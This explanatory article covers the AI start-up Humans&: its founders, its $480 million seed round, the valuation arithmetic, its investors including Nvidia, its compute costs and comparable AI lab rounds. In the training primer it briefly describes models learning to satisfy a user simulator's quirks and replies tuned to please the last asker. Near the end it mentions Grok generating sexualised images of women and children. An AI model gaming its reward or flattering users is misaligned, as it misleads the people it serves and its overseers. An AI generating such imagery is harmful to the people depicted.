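# Humans&amp; and its $480 million seed round

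## What the company is and what a reader needs to know first

Humans& is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that trains AI models to help people work together. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. The news drew notice largely because Humans& was a few months old and had about twenty staff and no product. Reuters, in *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026), took the size of the round as a sign of intense investor interest in new AI laboratories founded by veteran researchers.

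Eric Zelikman, the chief executive, founded Humans& with Georges Harik, Andi Peng, Yuchen He and Noah Goodman. Its investors describe it as a "frontier lab", meaning a company that tries to build AI models among the most capable in existence. According to the company's announcement, reported in *Humans& Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026), it planned to build a tool that coordinates work among people and AI systems without trying to do all of the work itself. The models would also ask users questions and store the answers, according to *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026).

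### Timeline

- September 2025: the founders start the company, according to Particle.news' *Humans& Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation*. Bowden's article of 21 January 2026 calls it three months old, which would point to October instead.
- 9 October 2025: Zelikman talks about the new venture on a technology podcast, in an episode that No Priors titled *Humans&* (2025). The pitch is that the industry has concentrated on making models clever and has neglected emotional intelligence.
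- October 2025: the first outside money arrives. Scale Venture Partners' *Humans&*, a portfolio page, gives this as the month of the firm's first investment.
- 31 October 2025: PANews, in *AI company Humans is in talks to raise $1 billion* (2025), relays a Forbes report that the company is seeking that sum at a $5 billion valuation.
- 20 January 2026: Humans& announces the $480 million round.
- July 2026: one of the five co-founders leaves.
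- October and November 2026: the company releases its first systems. They are Persimmon, a model that imitates users; Ampersand, an assistant for individuals and groups; Ampersand Tutor, a version trained to teach; and Boba, a consumer assistant that people text.

Humans& made its first release about nine months after the announcement, so nearly everything that journalists and investors wrote about the company in January 2026 concerns its intentions and its people. Their accounts conflict about the people.

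### Which laboratories the founders came from

Reuters wrote that "former OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI researchers" had founded the company. Alphabet is Google's parent, and xAI makes the Grok chatbot. Bowden, working from a New York Times report, listed the founders' former employers as Anthropic, xAI and Google and did not mention OpenAI. Readers who saw only the Reuters item could reasonably have grouped Humans& with the several companies that former OpenAI staff have started.

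The founders' biographies mostly support Bowden's version. According to Chowdhry, Zelikman was a doctoral candidate at Stanford and then an early employee of xAI. Harik was Google's seventh employee, according to Felicis, a venture firm whose partner had worked under Harik at Silicon Graphics before either of them joined Google. According to MATS's *Andi Peng*, a profile on a research training programme's site, Peng led national security safety evaluations at Anthropic while studying for a doctorate at MIT. Goodman's *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* lists five years at MIT, then Stanford from 2010. SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025), a contributor's profile from that April, adds a post as research engineer at Google DeepMind, so "Alphabet" in the Reuters sentence fits both Harik and Goodman.

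The remaining founder, Yuchen He, came to Humans& from xAI, as Zelikman did. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists a Yuchen He among its contributors. If this is the same person, one founder did once work at OpenAI, and Reuters was right about that, but its account was still misleading about where the group had come from and left out Anthropic, which had employed Peng.

The confusion most likely comes from the phrase "founding team", which in start-up usage often includes the first employees as well as the founders. Shortening it to "founders" wrongly counts those employees as founders. The company's investors used the phrase in the broader sense. DCVC describes a founding team from xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Scale Venture Partners gave a similar list when it announced its investment, but applied it to the "broader founding team" after naming only Zelikman and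 Harik as founders. Particle.news correctly lists five co-founders separately from the early hires, who came from OpenAI and elsewhere.

Chowdhry's article makes this slip within a few lines. It opens by saying that researchers from OpenAI and Meta, among other places, founded the company, and later gives much the same list of employers for the founding team. The slip also predates the January announcement. In October, PANews, citing Forbes, reported that Zelikman was starting the company with researchers from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but then named the co-founders as Harik, Goodman and Peng. Sources also differ on the number of founders. Forerunner, another investor, lists three on its page *humans&*.

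The founders came from xAI, Anthropic, Google and Stanford, and some of the early staff had worked at OpenAI.

### How a chat model is made

Bowden attributes the size of the Humans& seed round to the high cost of training models in new ways. PANews reported that the company's planned method would probably need more computing power than mainstream methods.

A chat model begins as a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The first and usually the longest stage of training is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next "token", which may be only part of a word). The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the word that really came next a little more probable. The error is usually measured as the negative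 logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word. If the text is "the meeting is on Tuesday" and the network gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. After trillions of these corrections, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

A model fresh from pretraining does not yet make a good assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that behaves as its makers want. Engineers usually start by training it further on examples of good replies, many of them written by people.

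The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training program shifts it towards whatever scored higher. Suppose it makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. Those two score 1, the others score 0, and the average is 0.5. The program makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to how far each attempt's score is from the average. Nobody has to write out a worked solution, as long as there is a way to score the attempts.

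Mathematics suits this method because answers can be checked instantly, but it is harder to score how well a model helps a group of people. In explaining its investment, Felicis argues that existing models are trained in "short-term learning loops" that reward the most immediate result that looks right, whereas a group's success depends on consequences that take time to appear. The remedy it describes is long-horizon training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the score depends on what happens over many steps or a long period.

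If a model helps six colleagues plan a conference over two hundred messages, scoring each message would favour replies that please whoever asked last. A single score at the end, based on whether the conference took place and the six were content with it, rewards the right thing but gives very little information about which of the model's contributions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is one reason long-horizon training is expensive, since each score requires a whole conversation and gives so little information.

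Scale Venture Partners overstates the contrast between Humans& and its competitors. In its post, the firm says the big laboratories optimise for "single-turn task completion", meaning one good reply to one request. But it also credits Zelikman with developing the recipe xAI used to train Grok 4 as an agent, a system that works through many steps, so large laboratories were already training over long sequences of actions. Humans& proposed to fill those sequences with other people, who have their own aims and their own memories of past events, instead of the files and web pages usually used to train agents.

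### Simulated users, model judges and open weights

Training of that kind is hard in practice because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts, and no company can hire enough people to sit through them all.

A user simulator is a model trained to write and act as a person would, so that developers can train or test other models against it. Ordinary chat models do this badly because post-training has made them patient and articulate, which real users often aren't. A model trained against a simulator may learn to satisfy the simulator's quirks and do less well with people. User simulation was part of the case for Humans& from the start, and Scale Venture Partners cites Zelikman's early research on it as a direct influence on the company's approach.

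An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores another model's output, usually against written criteria. It is cheap and quick, and it can grade things that have no single right answer, such as whether an explanation was clear. It also has biases, including a well-documented tendency to give higher scores to longer answers and to text that resembles its own. When a company reports that its assistant did well, it matters whether people or a model scored it, and whether the "users" in the test were simulated.

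An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and train further. Its makers may still keep the training data and code to themselves, so it isn't necessarily open source. A new company can avoid the enormous expense of pretraining by starting with someone else's open-weight model and doing only the post-training itself. Statements from January 2026 don't make clear whether Humans& planned to do this. Scale Venture Partners wrote that the company was training models "from the ground up", which would ordinarily suggest doing the pretraining too. Felicis wrote of "rebuilding models" around long-term reinforcement learning, which a company could do with a model that someone else had pretrained.

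### How a seed round works

A start-up has to pay for training long before it has customers, and it normally raises that money by selling part of itself. In a seed round, the company creates new shares and investors buy them. The cash usually goes to the company to spend on staff and computers, not to the founders. One or more lead investors negotiate the price, and others then join on much the same terms. The lead investors in the Humans& round were the venture firm SV Angel and Harik, one of the company's co-founders. Most seed rounds raise a few million dollars. Later rounds (Series A, Series B and so on) tend to be larger, because by then the company has results to show investors.

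The valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value before the new money goes in, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the amount raised. Reporters often don't say which one they mean.

Suppose two founders own all 8 million shares of a small software company, and an investor agrees that it is worth $8 million before the investment. Each share is then worth $1. The investor puts in $2 million and receives 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $10 million, and the investor owns 20 per cent. If the $8 million had instead been the post-money valuation, the company would have been worth only $6 million beforehand and each share only 75 cents. The same $2 million would have bought about 2.67 million shares, or 25 per cent of the company. The new investors'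 share of a company is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation.

A valuation reached in this way takes the price of a small stake, agreed between parties who all hope the company will grow, and scales it up to the whole company. Nobody has offered to buy the whole company for that amount. Venture investors also usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold for a low price. Each of their shares is therefore worth more than one held by the founders or staff, but the headline valuation prices every share as if it were preferred.

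Neither Reuters nor Chowdhry says whether the $4.48 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. It seems to be post-money, because subtracting the $480 million leaves exactly $4 billion, and negotiators tend to settle on round numbers. In that case, the new investors together would have bought about 10.7 per cent of Humans&, compared with about 9.7 per cent if the figure were pre-money.

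## The terms of the $480 million round

Two other reports point to a price of $4 billion before the new money. PANews wrote in October 2025 that Humans& was seeking $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, which leaves $4 billion without the investment. Goodwin, the law firm that advised Humans& on the deal, announced that the company had raised "over $500 million" at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, which again leaves roughly $4 billion. The founders probably settled on that price in the autumn and kept to it while the amount they expected to raise changed.

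This evidence is circumstantial. The October figure came from ongoing talks, and Goodwin may have rounded $4.48 billion, as Reuters did in its headline. Goodwin also does not specify whether its figure is pre-money or post-money.

The investors bought 10.7 per cent of the company if the valuation was post-money, or 9.7 per cent if it was pre-money. The difference matters little for control of the company, but the investors paid 12 per cent more for each share if the valuation was pre-money.

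Humans& raised less than half of the $1 billion it had reportedly sought. Raising the full amount at the same price would have meant selling 20 per cent of the company, about twice what existing shareholders gave up. Investors may have offered less than the founders wanted, or the founders may have decided they needed less.

### Conflicting totals

Goodwin's total is at least $20 million higher than the one Humans& announced. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026) described the round as closed on 20 January, so the extra money may have come in afterwards. Companies often let a few more investors buy at the same price in the weeks after the main closing.

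The extra money may also have come in earlier. Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote in *Announcing our investment in humans&* that Scale Venture Partners backed the founders before they had found an office, and the firm dates its first investment to October. Investors at that stage often pay under an agreement that converts to shares at the next priced round. Lawyers would count the converted sum, but a press release might leave it out. Goodwin worked on the deal and had good reason to know the total, so Humans& probably did raise slightly more than $480 million.

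Two other published figures look like mistakes. The headline of Bowden's article gives a valuation of $4.8 billion, but the text gives $4.48 billion, so the headline seems to be missing a digit. The funding database StartupIntros lists $960 million for Humans& over two rounds, which is twice $480 million. StartupIntros (2026) also has a second page for a $480 million seed round with the same lead investor, so the total evidently counts one round twice. The jobs site Simplify, whose profile of Humans& runs to September 2026, lists $480 million from a single round.

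### The investors

SV Angel, the venture firm that Ron Conway founded, led the round with Georges Harik. Chowdhry lists the other investors as Nvidia, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Alphabet's venture arm GV, Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective, and the venture firms Forerunner, S32, DCVC, Human Capital, Felicis and CRV. ChainCatcher's *AI startup Humans& completes $480 million seed funding round* (2026) adds Liquid 2, and Scale announced its own investment. StartupIntros also lists individuals, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and Stephen Balaban, whose company Lambda rents out Nvidia chips. It lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a personal investor too, but the database counts the same round twice, so its listing is weak evidence that he invested.

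Neither Chowdhry nor Goodwin breaks the total down by investor. An investor on the list could have contributed $100 million or a token sum, and the most famous ones did not necessarily provide most of the money.

The venture firms need the company to grow enormously. A fund that bought in at $4.48 billion and hopes to make ten times its money would need Humans& to be worth about $45 billion if the fund's stake were never diluted, or $64 billion if later investors took 30 per cent of the company. The investment makes sense only to investors who think Humans& could become one of the major AI companies, and the firms that explained their decisions do argue that it could. Ramakrishnan says Scale invested because of the founders' research, their record of putting models into wide use, and their determination to do something different from the big laboratories. Felicis based its case on the training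 method.

Alphabet, GV's parent, has more mixed interests. It trains its own models and rents out its own AI chips, so it could become a supplier to Humans&, a competitor, or both. Chowdhry mentions Bezos and the Emerson Collective without stating why they invested.

### A co-founder as lead investor

Because lead investors negotiate the price, Harik was on both sides of the deal. He gained as a founder if the price was high, since the company would sell a smaller stake for the same cash, and as a buyer if it was low.

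A higher valuation would leave Harik with a larger stake only if he bought a smaller fraction of the round than he already owned of the company. As an invented example, suppose he owned 20 per cent beforehand and put in a tenth of the money. He would finish with 18.9 per cent at a post-money valuation of $4.48 billion, but 18 per cent at $2.4 billion, where $480 million buys a fifth of the company. If he put in half the money instead, he would finish with 23.2 per cent at the higher valuation and 26 per cent at the lower one. Without the real figures, an outsider can't tell which valuation would have served him better.

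His part in the round also means that the 10.7 per cent overstates how much outside investors bought. If he supplied $100 million, for example, they bought only 8.5 per cent. Some accounts obscure his role. Bridge Middle East's *Humans& Raises $480M Seed Round at $4.48B Valuation* names SV Angel as the only lead, which makes it look as if an outsider alone set the price.

Harik's role as co-lead can also be seen more favourably, since he knew the team and its plans better than any outside investor could and was willing to buy shares at this price with his own money. SV Angel, the other lead, had no founder's stake to protect, and the remaining investors could have declined to invest. Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026) reported that Babuschkin was similarly putting up to $100 million into his own start-up, River AI, but that an outside firm, General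 Catalyst, was in talks to lead the round. A valuation set by an outside firm, without a founder as co-lead, is somewhat better evidence of market value.

### Nvidia as investor and likely supplier

Nvidia makes the chips on which most companies train AI models, so it could expect some of the money in the round to come back as sales. According to Bridge Middle East, Humans& said it planned to collaborate with Nvidia on hardware and software. The article gives no terms, and a plan to collaborate is much weaker than a commitment to buy chips.

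Nvidia's deals with other laboratories suggest what the plan might involve. Nvidia made what it called a significant investment in Thinking Machines Lab, which agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell. The two companies also agreed to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's hardware. In July 2026, Nvidia took a large stake in Safe Superintelligence, which, like Humans& in January, had no product. Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

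Joint work on software with Nvidia helps a small laboratory, because Nvidia's engineers know how to get the most out of its chips. It also makes the laboratory less likely to switch to another chipmaker, because code tuned for one manufacturer's chips takes time and money to move to another's.

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. Nvidia pays a laboratory for shares, the laboratory spends the cash on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia records the purchase as revenue. In Nvidia's accounts, the sale looks like demand from an independent customer. The value of its shares in the laboratory also depends partly on its own willingness to buy them. If the laboratory fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer. Telephone equipment makers had a similar problem around 2000, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt, although Nvidia is buying shares rather than lending.

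The worry applies to the share price as well. Suppose Nvidia invests $50 million and the laboratory then buys $50 million of chips that Nvidia would not otherwise have sold. Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so it earns back about $35 million and has in effect paid $15 million for the shares. Nvidia can therefore accept a valuation that a purely financial investor would refuse.

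The usual reply is that Nvidia doesn't need to pay anyone to buy its chips, and there is good evidence for this in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half of the chip-rental companies the research firm asked about older Nvidia chips had none left to rent, and that customers were renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. If another customer would have bought the same chips, the investment brings Nvidia no extra sales and the $35 million in the example disappears. But other laboratories that Nvidia has funded account for part of that shortage, so the reply is weaker for the industry as a whole than for any one deal.

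The accounting worry is minor for Humans&. Even if all $480 million had gone to Nvidia, it would have been less than half a per cent of the more than $130 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the financial year ending in January 2025. The effect on the valuation could matter more, depending on how much Nvidia invested and whether it helped set the price. SV Angel and Harik led the negotiations, which is some reason to think Nvidia didn't help set it.

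### What the money could buy

According to Particle.news, Andi Peng told Crunchbase News that Humans& expected to spend most of the capital on computing power for training. This is easy to believe, since twenty employees costing $1 million a year each would use about 4 per cent of the round annually. SiliconANGLE also suggested that the number of chips needed for reinforcement learning might explain the size of the round.

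The price of Nvidia's GB300, a rack of connected chips, gives a sense of scale. Nvidia has no official list price for it, according to Spheron's *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026), which puts analysts' estimates at $3.7 million to $6.5 million a rack. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $3.99 million. Nvidia's specification lists 72 main processors per rack, so Morgan Stanley's estimate works out to about $55,000 per processor.

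At $55,000 each, $480 million would buy about 8,700 chips, but Humans& would then have no money left for buildings, electricity or engineers. A young company is more likely to rent. The table shows hourly rents multiplied by the 26,280 hours in three years. The rents are for the B300, a chip of the same generation in a more conventional server. The middle row assumes a long contract at $125,000 to $150,000 per chip for the three years, or about $4.76 to $5.71 an hour.

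| Basis | Cost per chip | Chips for $480 million |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase only, Morgan Stanley's estimate in Akash Network | $55,000 | 8,700 |
| Purchase only, top of the range in Spheron | $90,000 | 5,300 |
| Three-year contract, assumed price | $125,000 to $150,000 | 3,200 to 3,840 |
| Three years at the August 2026 rent of $7.98 an hour in Akash Network | $210,000 | 2,300 |
| Three years at the late November 2026 rent of $10.85 an hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) | $285,000 | 1,700 |

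The contract price is the least certain number in the table. It is well below what a customer without a contract would have paid in the autumn, but rents were much lower when Humans& raised its money. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported that the B200, a slightly older chip, rented for $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later. EconoTimes put it at $9.52 by late November. The two price series may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the rent roughly quadrupled in about nine months. A company that signed a long contract in February could have had several times as much computing power for the same money as one that waited until the autumn.

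Humans& could also have gotten more from its budget by renting older chips. SemiAnalysis considers the H100, one generation older than the GB300, the best value for some kinds of training. Akash Network put the H100's August rent at $3.38 an hour. At that rate, $480 million would cover about 5,400 of them for three years, though each does far less work than a GB300. If Humans& kept a fifth of the money for salaries and other expenses, the 3,200 to 3,840 chips in the contract example would fall to about 2,560 to 3,070.

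This cluster is small by the standards of the largest laboratories. A GB300 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so even 3,840 chips would need only about 7.5 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the gigawatt that Thinking Machines agreed to deploy. Humans& could use the cluster to do a lot of post-training on an open-weight model, but it could not match the biggest companies at pretraining.

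## How the round compares with other very large seed rounds

PYMNTS, in *AI Startups Hit Unicorn Status at Seed Stage*, called Humans&'s $480 million seed round one of the largest ever. Very large seed rounds had only recently become common. Those of $100 million or more totaled a record $10 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase data cited by Institutional Investor (2025). A Crunchbase News article from spring 2026, republished by Cryptorank as *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies*, counted 27 such rounds since January 2025.

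The table lists the main seed rounds of at least $250 million in AI and neighbouring fields in 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Announced | Sum | Valuation | Founders' other or earlier employers | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | OpenAI | None |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Google, Google DeepMind | None on sale |
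| Ineffable Intelligence | Week of 25 April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Google DeepMind | None |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion pre-money | Meta, among others | None |
| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.48 billion | xAI, Anthropic, Google | None |
| Unconventional AI | December 2025 | $475 million | About $4.5 billion | Databricks, among others | None |
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million | Not stated | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None |
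| Walden Robotics | July 2026 | $300 million | Not stated | Toyota Research Institute | Unclear |
| Merge Labs | January 2026 | $252 million | About $850 million | OpenAI (Sam Altman), among others | None |

The valuations of AMI Labs, Unconventional AI and Merge Labs are those the press reported when each round was announced. Walden's entry comes from AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026). The newest entry is Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean started with three colleagues in August 2026. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) wrote that the company had 43 staff and had begun sharing early results with a small group of companies. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that the company has not said what it will sell.

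The companies' valuations before investment are surprisingly close. Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of David Silver, who used to run reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *From Plumbers to Moonshots, AI Investors Left Nothing Unfunded*. If that valuation is post-money, Ineffable was worth $4 billion before the investment, the same as Humans& on the most likely reading of Humans&'s own figures. By the same measure, Unconventional AI, which designs chips, was worth about $4 billion and AMI Labs $3.5 billion. These companies have little in common apart from well-known founders, so $4 billion looks more like a going rate for a famous team than four separate estimates of what each business might earn.

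The founders of Humans& gave up less of their company than founders in most other very large seed rounds, because they raised less money relative to its valuation. If the valuations were post-money, Humans& sold 10.7 per cent, while Ineffable sold about 22 per cent and Thinking Machines about 17 per cent.

### Where Humans& ranks

In January 2026, the Humans& round was the second-largest AI seed round since the start of 2025, far behind Thinking Machines and only $5 million ahead of Unconventional AI. By December it was fifth at best. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that Emulate was seeking up to $700 million. If that round has closed, the Humans& round ranks lower still.

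Any ranking of seed rounds depends on what companies choose to call a seed. The table excludes Ricursive Intelligence's $300 million round in January 2026 because it was a Series A. It also excludes Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos helped start in 2025 with a reported $6.2 billion, because reports did not describe that money as a seed round. PitchBook ignored the labels in its review of the last quarter of 2025 and discussed Humans& alongside Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI, each of which had raised $2 billion in a single round that year, about four times as much as Humans& raised.

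### Why investors pay these prices

Humans& had no sales in January, so investors could not value it on revenue. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, writes that venture firms are instead pricing particular researchers and the chance that they find a cheaper way to build AI. Sacra's *Investors Underwrite Frontier AI Teams* makes much the same argument about Thinking Machines, whose backers were paying for scarce researchers and enough computing power to train and release a model in time.

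Few people have taken a leading model through training, and most already have very good jobs. Investors valued Humans& at $4.48 billion, or about $224 million for each of its roughly twenty employees. That would be an absurd hiring cost, but competition for people with this experience is fierce. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses.

The need for computing power also raises the valuation. An ordinary software start-up can build a rough product cheaply and raise more if customers like it. An AI laboratory has to pay for much of its training before anyone knows whether the method works, so investors can't easily provide the money in small stages. Raising a large sum at once pushes up the valuation because founders typically sell about 20 per cent of their company in a seed round, according to Carta's *AI and Hardware Lead Hottest Startup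 Sectors for Seed*. A team that needs $480 million and won't sell more than 20 per cent needs a post-money valuation of at least $2.4 billion. Humans& was valued at nearly twice that, so its need for computing power explains only about half of its valuation.

The rest depends on the chance of a very large outcome. By January 2026 investors had valued Anthropic, then about five years old, at around $350 billion. If Humans& reached the same value and later investors took 30 per cent of it, the seed investors' 10.7 per cent would shrink to 7.5 per cent, worth about $26 billion, or 55 times what they paid. A 2 per cent chance of that outcome would be enough for them to break even on average, even if the shares were worthless in every other case. Companies that grow this large usually sell a much bigger share to later investors. If that share were 60 per cent, the chance would have to be a little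 over 3 per cent. These calculations also leave out the years of waiting. Even so, an investor could find the price acceptable without thinking success likely.

Investors also hope for some protection if the company fails, because a larger company might buy it for its staff. Holders of preferred shares can usually choose between getting their investment back first and taking a percentage of the sale price. If Humans& granted those terms and sold itself for $1 billion before raising more money, its seed investors would take back their $480 million, since 10.7 per cent of the price would be only $107 million. They would lose money if the company sold for less than $480 million, and would profit only if it sold for more than $4.48 billion.

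The protection is weaker when a buyer wants only the people. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot company that investors had valued at $4 billion the year before. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models, and some of that could go to investors. But Microsoft chose to arrange the deal that way, and a company usually gets nothing when its researchers simply resign and join a competitor.

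### What a tenfold return requires

Venture funds often look for a tenfold return on an early investment, because most of their early investments fail. For the seed investors in Humans&, a tenfold return would be a stake worth $4.8 billion. If their stake stays at 10.7 per cent, the company must be worth roughly $45 billion to provide that return. If the stake shrinks by 30 per cent, to 7.5 per cent, the company must be worth $64 billion.

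A buyer paying twenty times annual revenue would pay $64 billion for Humans& only if the company had $3.2 billion of revenue, which would take more than 13 million subscribers at $20 a month. Humans& would have to attract them while competing with assistants that much bigger companies already offer, sometimes for free.

Even a tenfold return may be too little. If a fund puts equal amounts into ten such laboratories, and one returns ten times the money while the other nine fail completely, the fund only gets back what it invested. To triple the fund, the winner would have to return thirty times the money, which for Humans& means a value of $192 billion after the same 30 per cent dilution. If one laboratory returned ten times the money and six of the other nine returned their investors' money through acquisitions, the fund would make a 60 per cent profit.

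The doubts are greater for the group as a whole. Investors call these companies "neolabs", meaning start-ups built around a research idea with no product plan. According to Rojas, 29 neolabs founded since June 2024 had raised $23 billion by October 2026, and fewer than 35 per cent of those studied had anything to sell. A tenfold return would be $230 billion. If the investors owned a fifth of the companies when they sold, the 29 together would have to be worth $1.15 trillion.

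The category could pay off even if nearly every company in it failed, whereas the argument above assumes that every laboratory must reach tenfold. If venture investors still held a fifth of one company worth as much as Anthropic was in January 2026, their stake would be worth $70 billion, about three times what all 29 companies had raised together. The backers of Humans& would still need it to be the exception, and they paid about three times as much for it as investors paid for some of its contemporaries.

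Garfinkle (2026) raised a broader concern in *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*. She cited a Crunchbase estimate that rounds of at least $100 million took more than 40 per cent of seed and Series A money in January 2026. (Her headline misreports this as 40 per cent of the rounds themselves.) She also wrote that AI companies were investing in and selling to one another, and that after so many huge numbers only a crash might still shock her.

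### What happened to earlier companies

Thinking Machines has the longest record of the companies in the table, and both sides can cite it. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had no product when she raised $2 billion in 2025. The company has since launched Tinker, a platform customers use to train models for their own purposes. In July 2026 it released a large open-weight model it had trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). By September its annualized revenue had passed $100 million, according to a source that Rojas cites.

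*Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that the lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. At that price, the seed investors would have a little over three times their money on paper, before any dilution since the seed round. The figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, which described the talks to investors in its funds. The firm has an interest in a high valuation, but it also has good access to the facts. The round was still in preparation in early November, according to a Russian-language report for RB.RU (Statsenko, 2026).

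A $40 billion valuation is about 400 times Thinking Machines' reported annual revenue, so the company would still have to grow enormously to justify it. It has also lost many of the people investors were paying for. Statsenko reports that a third of the team has left, including several founders, and that some went to Meta. The company still went on to release Inkling and raise its valuation, which suggests that a well-funded laboratory can survive such losses. Humans&, which had about twenty people in January and had lost one co-founder by July, could absorb them much less easily.

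Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that is trying to train models on less data, is a closer match in age. It raised a $180 million seed round at a $1.5 billion valuation in the same month as Humans&. Nine months later, according to Rojas, it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, when it had no product or revenue and a couple of dozen staff. Mirendil, whose chief executive came from Google DeepMind, raised a $200 million seed round in June 2026 and a $1 billion Series A in November. Mirendil did not disclose the new valuation, but *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) mentions earlier reports of talks at $5 billion.

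These increases show that a laboratory can raise a second round at a much higher price without having sold anything. They are weak evidence that the first price was right, partly because existing shareholders helped to set the second. Index Ventures invested in Flapping Airplanes' seed round and then co-led its Series A. Kleiner Perkins co-led both of Mirendil's rounds, and Accel, the likely leader of the new Thinking Machines round, has owned shares since the seed. An existing investor who leads a second round pays the higher price for new shares but can also report a gain on its old ones. New investors also helped to set the prices, with Lux Capital co-leading Flapping Airplanes' Series A and Clearlake Capital co-leading Mirendil's second round.

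Safe Superintelligence, which started in 2024, has a reported valuation of $32 billion, although Rojas notes that it has released neither research nor a product. Humans&, by contrast, had products out by November 2026, but Simplify's profile in September still listed only one round, so no later investor is known to have valued the company again.

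## The founders, why they left their laboratories, and the research they brought

The founders who explained publicly why they started Humans& gave different reasons, and only Andi Peng criticised a former employer.

### Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He

Zelikman, the chief executive, took leave from his Stanford doctorate to join xAI in March 2024. Goodman was one of his two advisers. According to Zelikman's website, he left xAI and started at Humans& in September 2025. He was one of many researchers who left xAI in 2025 and 2026.

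According to his own site, Zelikman worked on the pretraining data for Grok 2 at xAI, started the reinforcement learning that taught Grok 3 to reason, and developed the recipe for training Grok 4 as an agent. Ramakrishnan instead credits him with leading post-training for Grok 2. Zelikman's account is probably right, since he had little reason to leave out the bigger job.

His stated reason for starting the company is that models can "understand and empower people, instead of replacing or automating them away". According to a summary of his October 2025 interview on the No Priors podcast, he first saw automation as the way to free human potential, then came to appreciate how hard it is to understand what people want. He had spent eighteen months teaching Grok to think for longer, but a few weeks after the interview he wrote on X that humanity's biggest problems would be solved by many people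 working together with AI that understood them, not by an AI that thought for a thousand hours and came back with an answer.

None of these reasons for starting Humans& is a complaint about xAI. Landymore's hostile article for Futurism, *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*, brings up the sexualised images of women and children that Grok generated around the time of the launch. That scandal can't explain Zelikman's departure, because he had left xAI months earlier.

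Yuchen He also worked on Grok at xAI. The launch coverage has much less about him than about the other four. Landymore names him only as one of the two founders from xAI and does not quote him on why he joined.

### Andi Peng's objection to autonomy

In an interview with the New York Times, Peng gave the sharpest account of why a founder left. Metz published it at the launch in *An A.I. Start-Up Says It Wants to Empower Workers, Not Replace Them*, and Landymore and others then quoted it.

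Peng told the Times that Anthropic was training its model to work autonomously and loved to publicise how the model had worked for eight, 24 or 50 hours by itself. "That was never my motivation," she said. She thinks of people and machines as complementary.

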